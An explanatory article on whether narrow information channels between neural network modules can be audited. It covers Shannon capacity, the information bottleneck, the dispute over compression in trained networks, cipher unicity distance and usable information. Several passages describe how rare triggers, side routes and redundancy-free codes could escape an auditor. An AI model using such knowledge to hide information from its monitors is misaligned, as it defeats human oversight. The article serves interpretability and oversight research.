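# Auditability of narrow communication channels between neural network modules

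## What a narrow channel is and what auditing it would require

A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as a label, by passing lists of numbers through a long series of simple arithmetic steps. Training adjusts the weights, which are the numbers those steps multiply by, and no programmer decides what the intermediate lists mean. A communication channel exists wherever one part of a network passes its results to another part, or one network passes them to another. The channel is narrow if only a small amount of information can cross it at a time. Auditing it means inspecting from outside what crosses and correctly working out what information this gives the receiver.

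Large networks have billions of weights, and nobody can read them like ordinary source code. But if all the information that one module extracts from the input must pass through a narrow channel before another module can use it, an auditor might only need to monitor that channel.

### A network in two parts

A machine that sorts parcels in a depot might have two modules. A module is a neural network, or part of one, that computes something and passes the result on. The first module, the sender, processes a photograph of each parcel. The second, the receiver, chooses the parcel's chute without access to the photograph. Whatever passes between them for one parcel is the message.

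In an ordinary network the message would be an activation vector, the list of perhaps 512 numbers that a layer outputs for one input. In a much narrower design the sender may pass only one of four symbols, A, B, C or D. Either way the two modules need a code, a mapping from photographs to messages. Training produces this code but rewards only choosing the correct chute, so C might come to mean fragile parcels, parcels in bad light, or some mixture that has no name in English. The auditor, a person or program that is neither sender nor receiver, sees a stream of Cs and has to work out what C means. A message is legible if the auditor can state its meaning correctly.

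### Entropy, mutual information and capacity

The information that passes through a channel is usually measured in bits. Shannon set out the underlying theory in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948), which measures information by the number of possible messages from which one is selected. A switch with two positions holds one bit. N such switches have 2^N joint positions and hold N bits.

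Possibilities are rarely equally likely, and entropy takes account of this. It is the average uncertainty about a message before it arrives:

H(T) = −Σ p(t) · log₂ p(t)

Suppose the depot's sender outputs A half the time, B a quarter of the time, and C and D an eighth of the time each. The entropy is then ½·1 + ¼·2 + ⅛·3 + ⅛·3 = 1.75 bits. Shannon uses a source with these frequencies to show that coding A, B, C and D as 0, 10, 110 and 111 takes an average of 1.75 binary digits per symbol over a long message. If the four symbols were equally frequent, the entropy would be 2 bits, the maximum for four symbols.

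Mutual information is the number of bits that knowing one variable tells you, on average, about another:

I(X;T) = H(X) − H(X|T)

Here H(X|T) is the uncertainty about X that remains once T is known. In Shannon's example, a line carries 1,000 random binary digits a second, and noise flips one in a hundred. The line conveys 919 bits a second rather than 990, because the receiver does not know which digits are wrong, and that uncertainty subtracts 81 bits a second from the 1,000 sent. If the noise is so strong that each received digit is random regardless of what was sent, half the digits are still right by chance, but the formula correctly gives zero. In the depot there is no noise, and the sender always outputs the same symbol for the same photograph, so the mutual information between photograph and message is the entropy of the message, 1.75 bits.

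Capacity is the most information the channel can carry per message, whatever the sender does with it:

C = max I(input; output), over all the ways of choosing inputs

A noiseless channel with M distinguishable messages has a capacity of log₂ M bits per message. A teletype with 32 symbols has a capacity of 5 bits per symbol, and the depot channel has a capacity of 2 bits, although it carries only 1.75. An auditor can often work out capacity from the design alone, without knowing how the trained modules use the channel. This makes capacity a convenient place to start, but it is only an upper bound on how much information the channel carries.

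### Dimensions are not bits

A layer's width, the number of values in its activation vector, is a poor guide to its capacity, though people who build networks tend to describe narrow layers by their width. A real number has unlimited digits, so one could write the brightness of each pixel in a photograph as three digits, string the digits together after a decimal point, and send the whole photograph as a single number. Shannon noted that specifying a continuous quantity exactly takes infinitely many binary digits.

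A channel's number of dimensions can understate or overstate how much information it conveys. Computers store numbers with finite precision, so a 32-bit number can carry at most 32 bits, and 512 of them can carry at most 16,384. The receiver may use far less. If it responds only to whether a number is positive, it gets at most one bit from that number, or about 0.47 bits if the number is positive for nine inputs in ten.

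What brings the capacity of a continuous number down to something modest is noise. The standard model adds to each transmitted number a random error from a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution with variance N, and limits the average square of the transmitted number, its power, to P. The university lecture notes *Gaussian Channel* derive the capacity of one such dimension:

C = ½ · log₂(1 + P/N)

At a signal-to-noise ratio P/N of 15, this is ½ · log₂ 16, or 2 bits. A ratio of 3 gives 1 bit, 63 gives 3 bits and 255 gives 4, so each further bit requires roughly a fourfold increase in the ratio.

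The formula has a geometric derivation. If the sender uses the channel n times, the n transmitted numbers define a point in n-dimensional space. Noise moves the point, almost always to within a small sphere of radius about √(nN) around it. All the received points lie within a larger sphere of radius √(n(P+N)). The sender can use only as many points as there are small spheres that fit into the large one without overlapping, which is at most (1 + P/N)^(n/2). The logarithm of this bound, divided by n, is the capacity per dimension.

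By this measure, four dimensions at a ratio of 3 carry 4 bits, the same as one dimension at a ratio of 255. The limit on power matters as much as the noise. Without it, the sender could space its values so far apart that the noise never caused one to be mistaken for another, and the capacity would again be infinite. A designer who adds noise to a layer therefore also has to limit the size of the activations, or training can scale up the signal until the noise makes no difference.

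### What the receiver can make of a message

Suppose the receiver's output Y depends on the photograph X only through the message T. The data processing inequality then states that

I(X;Y) ≤ I(X;T)

Later processing cannot add information about the input. Shannon proved that no operation on a signal before it enters a communication channel or after it leaves can increase the amount of information that gets through. If the message carries 1.75 bits about the parcel, a receiver with a trillion weights still has at most 1.75 bits about it.

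This is a strong guarantee, and it doesn't require understanding the receiver. The inequality limits how much information the receiver can get about this parcel, but not what the receiver does in response. One bit is enough to start a stored routine of any length. The inequality also doesn't account for the effort needed to extract the information. Someone without the key can get almost nothing from an enciphered letter, even though it carries as much information about its contents as the plain text does for someone with the key.

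### What an auditor has to find out

The formulas give an upper bound on how much information can pass. An auditor of the depot channel would also need to know what each message means, whether the receiver uses it, and whether anything reaches the receiver by another path.

Information theory doesn't explain what messages mean, which Shannon, its founder, called "irrelevant to the engineering problem", so an auditor has to investigate meaning empirically. One can collect the photographs that lead the sender to output C, propose a description ("fragile"), and use it to predict which new photographs will produce a C. If the predictions fail, the description is wrong or incomplete. For example, the sender might output C only for fragile parcels from one warehouse. The label "fragile" is then accurate, but the receiver can also learn from C where the parcel came from. Information that a message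 carries beyond its label or plain reading is called leakage.

Mutual information alone cannot show whether the receiver uses the message, because that is a causal question. If one module estimates a parcel's weight and another estimates its size, their outputs will share a good deal of information even if nothing passes between them, because big parcels tend to be heavy. To test for a causal effect, the auditor can keep the photograph the same, replace the C with an A, and see whether the parcel goes down a different chute. If the auditor draws the replacement messages at their usual frequencies, the receiver gets only familiar symbols, and any change in its behaviour comes from the mismatch between symbol and parcel.

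Information can also reach the receiver by side routes, which bypass the inspected channel. The receiver might also get a small copy of the photograph, the weight from a scale, or input through a connection that skips the four symbols and was added to make training easier. With a side route, the guarantee of the data processing inequality no longer holds, because Y no longer depends on X through T alone. An auditor who reads every message correctly can still be wrong about what information the receiver has. The auditor may also misread the messages, since a symbol that looks meaningless by itself may be informative when combined with the weight.

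### Why size matters

If a channel is small enough, an auditor can test every possible message. An 8-bit channel has 2⁸ = 256 possible messages. At one minute per message, a person can feed them all to the receiver and record its responses in a table in a little over four hours. If the receiver gets no information by another route and keeps no memory of earlier messages, the table is complete. It would include any message that makes the receiver do something alarming, even if the sender has never sent it.

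A 40-bit channel has about 1.1 trillion possible messages, and checking them all at one a second would take nearly 35,000 years. A computer could run through them faster, but somebody would still have to judge the results. Sampling can't replace the full list if the concern is a rare trigger, because a million randomly chosen messages cover less than a millionth of the possibilities. An 8-bit channel carries 40 bits in only five messages, so if the receiver remembers its last five messages, the auditor needs the 35,000-year table instead of the four-hour one.

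Structure can reduce the number of entries needed to describe a code. If a 40-bit message consists of five 8-bit fields, each with its own meaning and effect, then five tables of 256 entries, or 1,280 entries in all, describe the whole code. The auditor would have to establish that the fields are independent, and training does not guarantee that they will be.

Even a complete table of what the receiver does with each message doesn't show what the messages mean, because a message's meaning lies in the set of inputs that lead the sender to produce it. Modules can learn a code whose messages are easy to list but hard to interpret. If a million photographs are spread over 256 messages, each message covers about 3,900 photographs on average, and those photographs may have nothing in common that a person would recognise.

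### Why people expect narrow channels to help

The preference for simple connections between parts is older than neural networks. *Modularity*, a book of essays from the online forum LessWrong, makes the familiar argument that self-contained components are easier to inspect and debug. But components whose boundaries are much simpler than their insides cannot share all their information, which can cause coordination failures.

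A research project on modularity in neural networks, which began at the 2022 AI Safety Camp, applied the idea to networks whose parts nobody had designed separately. People explain how to tell a cat from a dog using separate concepts, such as whiskers and face shape, and a network whose modules matched such concepts would be much easier to understand. The group wanted to locate modules by the information they exchange. They distrusted the more common method of adding up connection weights, because two strong connections can cancel each other out. They drew the border between modules where the least information crosses, so narrow channels are part of their definition of modularity. It is less clear whether training reliably produces such modules. The group tried to reproduce an earlier experiment in which small evolved networks had split into two readable halves, but mostly got tangled networks.

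In *Scarce Channels and Abstraction Coupling*, John Wentworth (johnswentworth, 2023) offers a more hopeful picture. He contrasts twelve people in a tiny house, where privacy is scarce, with a few hundred fur trappers scattered over half of Montana, where communication is scarce because every link takes work. He hypothesizes that neural networks start out like the trappers. To form a channel across a network, training has to adjust every piece along the path to pass on the right information, so longer channels take more adjustment. Long-range channels should then form only where the task rewards them, and should stay about as small as the task allows.

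If this hypothesis is right, networks already contain narrow channels that auditors could find. johnswentworth offers it as plausible without defending it, and he points out one way it could fail. Two channels may depend on the same weights, so training that strengthens the intended one may also strengthen an unintended one, creating a side route that nobody built. Lucius Bushnaq replied in the comments that whatever discourages intended channels should also make accidental ones rare. That seems fair as a general expectation, but an auditor would still have to check the particular network being audited.

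Erik Jenner raised a more fundamental objection in the same discussion. If a network has random weights, layers of equal width, and reversible steps, then with probability one the whole network is reversible, and its output retains all the information about its input. Channels in such a network are not scarce when measured in bits, but little of the information is in a form that anything downstream could easily use. Jenner concluded that mutual information is the wrong measure for the argument. johnswentworth replied that this was "probably basically correct", at least on the simplest way of viewing neural networks. It would therefore be unwise to rely on training to produce narrow channels by default. A designer who wants one can instead add a training penalty for each bit that crosses it, which is the idea behind the information bottleneck.

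## The information bottleneck: keeping the relevant signal and dropping the rest

The information bottleneck is a rule for choosing what a message should contain. It rewards a message for the information it carries about something the receiver needs to know, and subtracts a penalty for the information it carries about the input. Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999) introduced the rule in *The information bottleneck method*, partly in response to Shannon, who had left meaning out of his theory. They argued that information theory can identify which information is relevant, provided someone first specifies a second variable that the information should be about.

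Tishby and colleagues used speech as their main example. A transcript has far lower entropy than the sound wave, so someone who wants only the words can compress a recording by orders of magnitude without losing any of them. Identifying the speaker requires keeping different features of the same sound. Rate distortion theory, the older theory of lossy compression, requires an engineer to specify in advance how bad each possible error would be, and nobody knows the right formula for speech. Tishby and colleagues' method instead uses the statistics of recordings paired with transcripts to determine how bad each error is.

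### The objective and its trade-off

Call the input X, the message T, and the thing the receiver needs to know Y. The sender's code is p(t|x), the probability of sending message t when the input is x. The best code minimises

I(X;T) − β·I(T;Y)

I(X;T) is the number of bits the message carries about the input, useful or not. I(T;Y) is the number of bits it carries about Y. The weight β makes one bit about Y count as much as β bits about X.

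The sender makes T from X alone, so by the data processing inequality T can't carry more information about Y than it does about X. If β is 1 or less, no message can therefore score above zero, which is the score for sending the same symbol for every input. As β grows, the highest-scoring messages include finer detail, as long as that detail is relevant to Y.

The trade-off curve plots the largest achievable I(T;Y) against I(X;T). It rises and then flattens because a good code sends the most informative distinctions first. Where the curve is smooth and bends throughout, each β corresponds to the single point where the slope is 1/β. At β = 4, for example, the best code includes any further bit about X that adds at least a quarter of a bit about Y.

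### What the best code looks like

Tishby and colleagues proved that the best code satisfies

p(t|x) = p(t)/Z · exp(−β·KL[p(y|x) || p(y|t)])

Z is a constant for each x that makes the probabilities add up to 1. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how badly one probability distribution stands in for another:

KL[p || q] = Σ p(y) · log (p(y)/q(y))

The Kullback–Leibler divergence in the formula compares the distribution of Y given the input with the distribution of Y given the message. It is zero if the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. The sender is therefore likely to use messages that lead to nearly the same predictions as the input, especially when β is large.

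Suppose Y is whether a parcel in the previous section's depot is fragile, and one photograph implies a 90% chance that it is. Among the parcels that currently get message C, 80% are fragile, and among those that get A, 10% are. The divergence from the photograph's prediction is 0.05 bits for C and 2.54 bits for A. If the sender has only these two messages and uses them equally often, the formula gives an 89% probability of sending C for this photograph at β = 1.2 and 97% at β = 2.

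This is only one step of the calculation, because changing the code changes which parcels get C, which changes the 80%. The formula therefore defines the best code partly in terms of itself. The 1999 paper gives a procedure that recomputes p(t|x), p(t) and p(y|t) in turn, each from the others, until they stop changing.

The formula depends on the photograph only through p(y|x). Two photographs that predict the same thing about Y are therefore treated the same, however different they look, which is how irrelevant detail is dropped. As a result, inputs that produce the same message may have nothing in common except what they predict.

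### Sufficient and minimal messages

A message T is sufficient for Y if it keeps all the information the input X contains about Y, so I(T;Y) = I(X;Y). The whole input is always sufficient. A sufficient message is minimal if it carries the least information about the input of any sufficient message. A minimal sufficient message can be computed from any other sufficient message, since it makes no distinction that the others leave out.

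Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, note that exact solutions of this kind exist only for very special distributions. With real data, almost every photograph implies a slightly different probability for Y, so a message that preserved all these differences could drop very little. The bottleneck method therefore lets the sender randomise the message and keep most, rather than all, of the relevant information.

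### A worked example

A small case shows what the objective determines and what it leaves open. Objects have three attributes, colour, shape and size. Each has two equally likely values, independent of the others, so X holds 3 bits. The receiver needs to know shape and size, so Y holds 2 bits. Here is how some possible messages score at β = 2, where lower is better:

| What the message reports | I(X;T) | I(T;Y) | Score |
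|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Colour | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Shape | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Shape and size | 2 | 2 | −2 |
| Colour, shape and size | 3 | 2 | −1 |

The best message reports shape and size and drops colour. It is sufficient and minimal, and optimizing the objective produces it without anyone labelling colour as irrelevant.

Now suppose the sender writes its four messages as pairs of bits. There are 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 ways to assign the four pairs to the four kinds of object. These are two of them:

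| Object | Code 1 | Code 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Large cube | 00 | 00 |
| Small cube | 01 | 01 |
| Large ball | 10 | 11 |
| Small ball | 11 | 10 |

In code 1, the first bit is shape and the second is size. In code 2, the first bit is still shape, but the second is 1 for small cubes and large balls. By itself, this second bit carries no information about shape or size, so an auditor who compared it with each attribute in turn would find no relationship and might conclude that it was noise.

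In 8 of the 24 codes, each bit stands for one attribute, since either attribute can come first and either value of each attribute can be written as 1. In the other 16, one bit mixes shape and size, as in code 2. All 24 score exactly −2. The proportion of codes with one attribute per bit shrinks quickly as messages get longer. With three relevant attributes, there are 40,320 ways to assign the eight messages, and each bit stands for one attribute in only 48 of them.

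The objective thus determines what the message contains but not how it is encoded, because mutual information doesn't change under any reversible recoding. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby consider this an advantage because it lets them compare networks with different internal codes. They note that two layers can be equivalent in this sense even if their individual neurons encode entirely different features, and they call the interpretation of a single neuron "practically meaningless". An auditor who wants the tidy code needs something beyond this objective, such as a constraint on the sender or a penalty on mixing.

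### Training a network with a bottleneck

Training a neural network on this objective requires the two mutual informations, which are usually too hard to compute for inputs like photographs. *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck* (Alemi, Fischer and colleagues, 2016) replaces each of them with a bound that a network can compute from examples.

Their sender is noisy. For each input it outputs a mean μ and a spread σ for each of K numbers, and the message is a random draw from the bell curves they describe. The receiver turns the message into a probability q(y|t) for each label. Training minimises the average over the examples of

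−log q(y|t) + β·KL[p(t|x) || r(t)]

Here r(t) is a fixed reference distribution, a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1 in every dimension. The left-hand term is the ordinary classifier loss, and minimising it raises a lower bound on I(T;Y). Alemi and colleagues attach β to the compression term, so a larger β means a narrower channel, the reverse of the 1999 convention.

The penalty is an upper bound on the information passed. The exact value of I(X;T) is the average divergence between p(t|x) and p(t), the distribution of messages over all inputs together. Computing p(t) would require averaging over every possible input, so the method substitutes r(t). The effect of the substitution is

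average KL[p(t|x) || r(t)] = I(X;T) + KL[p(t) || r(t)]

Since a divergence is never negative, the penalty can exceed the information conveyed but can't fall below it. A sender that ignored its input and always drew a number from the same bell curve, centred on 3 with variance 1, would convey nothing and still incur a penalty of 6.5 bits. Training tends to remove this kind of excess.

For one dimension, the penalty is ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²) nats, where one nat is about 1.44 bits. It is zero when μ = 0 and σ = 1, which makes the message pure noise. With μ = 1 and σ = 0.1, it is about 3.3 bits. A large μ or a small σ raises the penalty, so the sender can't scale up its signal to overcome the noise without increasing the penalty.

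This gives an auditor a useful number, but it is an average over the training data, not a capacity. If one input in a million produced a message that used 1,000 extra bits, the average penalty would rise by a thousandth of a bit. A rare trigger could therefore pass through the channel without visibly changing its measured width.

Alemi and colleagues tested the method on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, with messages of 256 numbers. The network misclassified 1.13% of test images, against 1.38% for an ordinary network. Errors rose sharply once β passed about 0.01. They attributed this to the message holding less than log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, the minimum needed to distinguish ten digits. The best results came when the bound was roughly 10 to 100 bits, far less than 256 numbers could hold but several times what is needed to identify a digit. Some of the excess may be due to the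 bound being loose, but a designer who tunes β for accuracy cannot assume that the message contains only the label.

They also trained a version with two-number messages, which they could plot. At intermediate values of β, it still classified well, although the noise blurred together images of the same digit. They observed that an outsider would struggle to tell which image a message came from. This helps privacy and shows that the messages dropped irrelevant detail, as intended.

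The code is still arbitrary in this version. The reference distribution is the same in every direction, so one can rotate all the two-number messages by any angle, and rotate the receiver's weights to match, without changing the loss. There is now a continuous range of equivalent codes instead of 24. The 256-number sender adds noise to each number separately, which removes some of this freedom, but one can still swap numbers or reverse their signs without changing the loss.

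A later variant, the conditional entropy bottleneck, more directly penalizes what an auditor would call leakage, the information I(X;T|Y) that the message carries about the input beyond the label. It uses a separate reference distribution for each label, and the resulting penalty bounds I(X;T|Y). *Geometric and Information Compression of Representations in Deep Learning* (Adilova, Petzka and colleagues, 2026) uses this method and explains that training the reference distributions alongside the sender keeps the gap between the bound and the true value small. The bound covers only how much extra information the message carries, so an auditor would still have to find out what that information is about. Later methods place a bottleneck on each part of the input separately or add one to a model whose messages are named concepts.

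### What counts as relevant

In all these versions, "relevant" means whatever helps predict the chosen Y in the data supplied. Suppose half the depot's parcels are fragile. One warehouse packs most of the glassware and also uses red tape, so tape colour matches fragility in 95% of the training photographs. Padding has more to do with fragility, but visible padding matches it in only 90% of the photographs because the camera often misses the padding. Each cue takes one bit to report. The tape provides 0.71 bits about fragility and the padding 0.53, so reporting the tape scores better at any β. If the warehouse changes its tape, the message becomes useless, and this risk can't be seen in the training score.

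Whether such cues are spurious depends on what will happen outside the training data, and the objective contains no information about this. Tishby and colleagues assume that the joint distribution of X and Y is given, and leave obtaining a good enough sample to other work. If two cues always occur together in the data, the objective can't distinguish them. For example, if all the cubes are red and all the balls are blue, a message that separates cubes from balls also separates red from blue.

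A designer may also want the message to leave out something that predicts Y, such as a person's sex in a model that predicts income, but the bottleneck will tend to keep it. Alemi and colleagues contrast their method with the variational fair autoencoder, an earlier design in which the user specifies which sensitive parts of the input to ignore. Their method finds the irrelevant parts automatically, which saves work, but the designer no longer chooses what to exclude.

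### When the input settles the answer

In the worked example, the object fully determines its shape and size, just as each image in most classification datasets has one correct label. This causes further trouble. Kolchinsky, Tracey and Van Kuyk (2018) show in *Caveats for information bottleneck in deterministic scenarios* that the bottleneck behaves quite differently when Y is a function of X.

The trade-off curve then consists of two straight lines. It rises with a slope of 1, each bit about X adding one bit about Y, until the message holds the whole label, which takes 2 bits in the worked example. After that it is flat. Because the rising part is straight, a designer can't narrow the channel gradually by changing β. In the 1999 convention, every β above 1 selects the corner, where the message holds the full label, and every β below 1 selects an empty message. At exactly 1, all points on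 the rising line are equally good.

Kolchinsky and colleagues saw this on MNIST, using a noisy message of two numbers. Varying β produced only three kinds of result: an uncompressed message carrying about 11.5 bits about the image; ten compact clusters, one per digit; and total collapse. The collapse came earlier than the theory predicts, which they attribute to practical details of the optimisation. They propose squaring the compression term, so that each further bit is penalised more than the last. With that change, increasing β gave ten clusters, then six, then three, then one.

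Almost any β leads to the corner, which may be an advantage for a designer who wants only that point. The difficulty arises when the channel is narrower than the label. In a classifier of a thousand kinds of object, the objective does not favour merging border collies with golden retrievers over merging either with teapots. Kolchinsky and colleagues prove that every point on the curve can be reached by a message that gives the full label with some probability and otherwise a fixed symbol. In the worked example, a sender could report both shape and size half the time, at random, and send a blank the other half. That message carries 1 bit about X and 1 bit about Y, so it scores the same as one that always reports shape.

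Their network could not represent random forgetting of this kind, so it merged digits. In one run with three clusters, 1 and 7 each had their own cluster and the other eight digits shared the third. Other runs at the same setting grouped the digits differently. The ten digits are about equally common, so all 45 ways of grouping them into eight, one and one score nearly the same. An auditor who had worked out the code from one training run would have to start again after the next, because the content of the messages is arbitrary here, and not just their names as with the object labels.

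They also conclude that if a network with several layers in sequence classifies every training image correctly, every layer must contain the full label, since a layer that had lost part of it could not pass it on. Later layers can still hold less information about the image than earlier ones, as long as they keep the label. All three results hold approximately when X nearly determines Y, so the problems remain even if a few labels are ambiguous.

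### The dispute over compression in ordinary networks

If ordinary training compressed messages on its own, auditors would get the benefits of a bottleneck without having to add one. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby claimed in 2017 that it does. They trained small networks to assign one of two labels to 4,096 possible inputs, and estimated how much information each layer carried about the input and the label during training. Both quantities rose quickly at first. Then, for most of training, information about the input slowly fell. They attributed this compression phase to the randomness of stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method, which adjusts the weights using small random samples of the data. They believed compression largely explained why deep networks generalise, that is, perform well on inputs they haven't seen.

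In *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning* (2019, first presented in 2018), Saxe, Bansal and colleagues disputed each part of this. They reproduced the original result, then changed the activation function, which each neuron applies to its total input. The original networks used tanh, which levels off at −1 and 1. The compression phase disappeared with ReLU, a more common function that sets negative values to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged.

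The explanation lies in how the experimenters measured information. They divided each neuron's range into 30 equal bins, which the network itself doesn't use, and counted how many activations fell into each. As training increases the weights, a tanh neuron's activations are more often close to −1 or 1, so more of them fall into the two end bins and the estimate drops towards 1 bit. Saxe and colleagues also got similar compression without random sampling, and found networks that generalised without compressing. They did confirm a weaker claim, that hidden layers lose information about inputs irrelevant to the task, but this happened while the network was learning the task, not in a later phase.

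Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018) explained in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* why the measurements had been so fragile. In a tanh network without noise, 4,096 distinct inputs almost always produce 4,096 distinct activation vectors, even in a layer of two neurons, because activations can differ by arbitrarily small amounts. The true mutual information between the input and any layer is therefore 12 bits throughout training, and for continuous inputs it is infinite. Any rise or fall in the estimate had to be an artefact of the binning used to compute it. Erik Jenner raised the same fact against the idea that channels in trained networks are naturally scarce.

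They then added a little noise to every neuron, which makes the quantity finite and meaningful, and developed an estimator with proven error bounds. Small amounts of noise barely affected accuracy. Some of these networks did compress, and in each case the information tracked how tightly the activation vectors of similar inputs clustered together, since noise makes nearby points indistinguishable. The binning in the 2017 experiments had measured the same clustering. The arrangement of the messages had changed in those experiments, but a receiver with fine enough resolution would have lost no information.

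Later experiments didn't settle whether a compression phase is normal. *Information Bottleneck* (2021), an exact analysis of networks with a limited number of activation levels, cites a review listing six studies that observed the phase, six that did not and nine with mixed results. *Information Bottleneck Analysis of Deep Neural Networks via Lossy Compression* (2023) found no clear large-scale compression after fitting and suggested there might be several shorter phases. By contrast, *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) cites a 2023 analysis that found both fitting and compression phases in VGG16, an image classifier.

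By 2026 the argument had moved to what can be measured reliably. In *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks*, Nothnagel and Geiger (2026) avoided the problem of infinite information by training 375 networks in which the neurons they measured output only 0 or 1. Even then, with 10,000 test images, estimating information by counting messages is reliable only for layers of up to about ten binary neurons. In much wider layers, nearly every image produces its own message, and the estimate stays at log₂ 10,000, or 13.3 bits, whatever the true value is. Nothnagel and Geiger conclude that many earlier analyses were unreliable. An auditor measuring a wide channel by counting its messages would face the same limit.

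Within the reliable range, information about the input usually fell during training, in most cases by at least a quarter from its peak. One network trained on MNIST ended with little more than 3.3 bits in its hidden layers, which suggests that they had mostly collapsed to ten patterns, one for each digit. But compression was not consistently associated with better performance on new data. The relationship depended on the task, the architecture and the regularisation (penalties that discourage large weights). The evidence therefore supports only a weaker form of the original theory, in which some networks compress during training under some conditions, with no general link to generalisation. *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (2025) cites the ReLU networks that generalised without compressing as a reason to reformulate the theory.

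Low information probably does not make messages fall into neat groups, either. Adilova and colleagues compared information and clustering across about 500 models, eight architectures and five datasets of images and text. Less information tended to go with tighter clustering by class, but the relationship was not linear, and some training settings reversed it. Their toy model shows why low information does not guarantee clusters. A message carries little information about its input if inputs of the same class produce nearly identical vectors, or if the vectors are spread out and heavy noise blurs them. An auditor could try to name the few compact clusters in the first case, but would find no clusters in the second, even though the channel is equally narrow.

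## Why a compressed message can be harder to read

An outsider who sees only the messages has to work out the code from patterns in them, and compression removes patterns. Shannon showed this in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949), which applies his theory of information to ciphers. In his model, the sender and receiver share a secret key that selects one code from a set. An eavesdropper knows the set and how often each message occurs in ordinary language, but not the key.

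### How much text it takes to break a cipher

A simple substitution cipher replaces each letter of the alphabet with another, using the same replacements throughout. There are 26! possible keys, about 4 × 10²⁶. If all are equally likely, the eavesdropper's uncertainty about the key, H(K), is log₂ 26!, or 88.4 bits.

The eavesdropper can reduce this uncertainty because English is redundant. Twenty-six equally likely letters would carry 4.7 bits each, but a letter of English text carries only about 1.5, since some letters are much more common than others and u almost always follows q. The difference of 3.2 bits per letter is the redundancy, D.

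Each wrong key turns the intercepted text into some string of letters, and only a fraction 2^(−DN) of all strings of N letters are plausible English. The number of wrong keys that still give a plausible reading is therefore about

2^(H(K) − DN)

This falls to one when N = H(K)/D, which for the substitution cipher is 88.4/3.2, or about 28 letters. Shannon called this length the unicity distance. At 40 letters, the chance that any wrong key survives is about one in a trillion.

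The formula treats the readings from wrong keys as random strings, which is only roughly true. Shannon used a lower figure for redundancy, but also allowed for the letters that a short text doesn't contain, and arrived at about 27 letters. This agreed with experience, since thirty letters nearly always had a single solution, while for twenty it was usually easy to find several.

An eavesdropper with less text than the unicity distance can find a wrong solution more likely than the right one. Shannon gave the example of the letters "creas", from the middle of "increases", encrypted by shifting every letter by the same number of places. After four letters, the correct reading, CREA, had a probability of 37%, and the incorrect PERN had 63%. The fifth letter identified the correct reading. He concluded that a solution is trustworthy only if it fits considerably more text than the unicity distance,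 and cited the supposed ciphers in Shakespeare as solutions that analysts may have read into the text. An auditor who assigns a meaning to a symbol after seeing only a few examples runs the same risk.

### When no redundancy is left

Call the plain text M and the enciphered text E. Anyone who has the key can compute either from the other, so M and the key together hold exactly as much information as E and the key together:

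H(M) + H(K) = H(E) + H(K|E)

H(E) is largest when all strings of letters are equally likely. The intercepted text therefore reduces uncertainty about the key by at most the difference between that maximum and H(M). This difference is the total redundancy of the plain text. If the redundancy is zero, eavesdroppers learn nothing about the key, however much traffic they intercept.

Shannon therefore suggested removing redundancy before enciphering, after which almost any simple cipher would do. Even deleting the vowels cuts redundancy by a factor of three or four, which would extend the unicity distance from 28 letters to about 85 or 110. But without redundancy, one wrong letter in transmission can garble the surrounding text for the receiver.

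The same reasoning applies to the depot. Suppose the auditor knows how common each of four kinds of parcel is, but not which symbol stands for which kind. There are 24 possible codes, as with the relabelled objects in the previous section, so H(K) is 4.6 bits. If the kinds make up a half, a quarter, an eighth and an eighth of the parcels, each message carries 1.75 bits over a 2-bit channel, leaving 0.25 bits of redundancy. By counting symbols, the auditor can soon identify the two common kinds, but can never tell the two rare ones apart because they are equally frequent. If all four kinds are equally common and arrive in random order, the auditor can't identify any of them by counting.

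Redundancy depends on how close the information sent comes to the channel's capacity, so dropping irrelevant information is not enough by itself to remove redundancy. A sender that has exactly 2 bits to convey over a 2-bit channel must use all four symbols equally often and in no predictable order. Narrowing a channel until it is only just wide enough therefore removes the patterns an outsider would need to read the traffic.

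### What an auditor has that an eavesdropper lacks

Someone auditing a neural network may have its inputs, outputs and weights as well as its messages. Seeing one parcel of each kind with its symbol is enough to work out the depot's code. With the sender's weights, the auditor can compute the message for any photograph. Shannon noted that a system with only one possible key has no secrecy, because the eavesdropper has the same information as the receiver. His impossibility result therefore applies to auditors who see only the messages, for example in logs from a system with private weights.

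The auditor can use the weights to compute which symbol each photograph produces, but still has to work out what photographs with the same symbol have in common. Shannon's result also concerns an eavesdropper with unlimited time. A real auditor has a limited set of methods, and a message may contain information that none of them can extract.

### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define information relative to a particular reader. They represent the reader by a set V of functions, each of which turns a message T into a probability for every possible value of Y. The set must allow the reader to ignore the message. The reader's remaining uncertainty after seeing the message is the lowest average error that any function in V achieves:

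H_V(Y|T) = min over f in V of the average of −log₂ f[T](Y)

H_V(Y) is the same quantity when the reader gets no message. The usable information is the difference:

I_V(T→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|T)

If V contains every possible function, this equals Shannon's mutual information. With a smaller V it can be much lower.

For example, suppose the message is two bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the parcel is fragile if the bits differ. A receiver that compares the bits always knows whether the parcel is fragile, so the message gives it 1 bit of information about fragility. Suppose the auditor uses logistic regression, which multiplies each bit by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. Half the parcels are fragile whether the first bit is 0 or 1, and the same is true of the second bit. The auditor's best prediction is therefore 50% for every parcel, so the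 message gives the auditor 0 bits of information about fragility.

If the message gains a third bit, which is 1 when the first two differ, the auditor's usable information rises from 0 to 1. The data processing inequality rules out such a gain in mutual information. Xu and colleagues make the same point with RSA, a common encryption method. With unlimited computing power, anyone could recover the plain text, so the encrypted text contains as much information in Shannon's sense. For a reader limited to ordinary language processing, its usable information is close to zero until someone decrypts it.

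Activation vectors can have the same problem without any encryption. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes that a vector that encodes Y in a highly nonlinear way may have high mutual information with Y but little usable information about it. One example, from Erik Jenner, is a random network that preserves its whole input, but in a form that nothing downstream can easily use.

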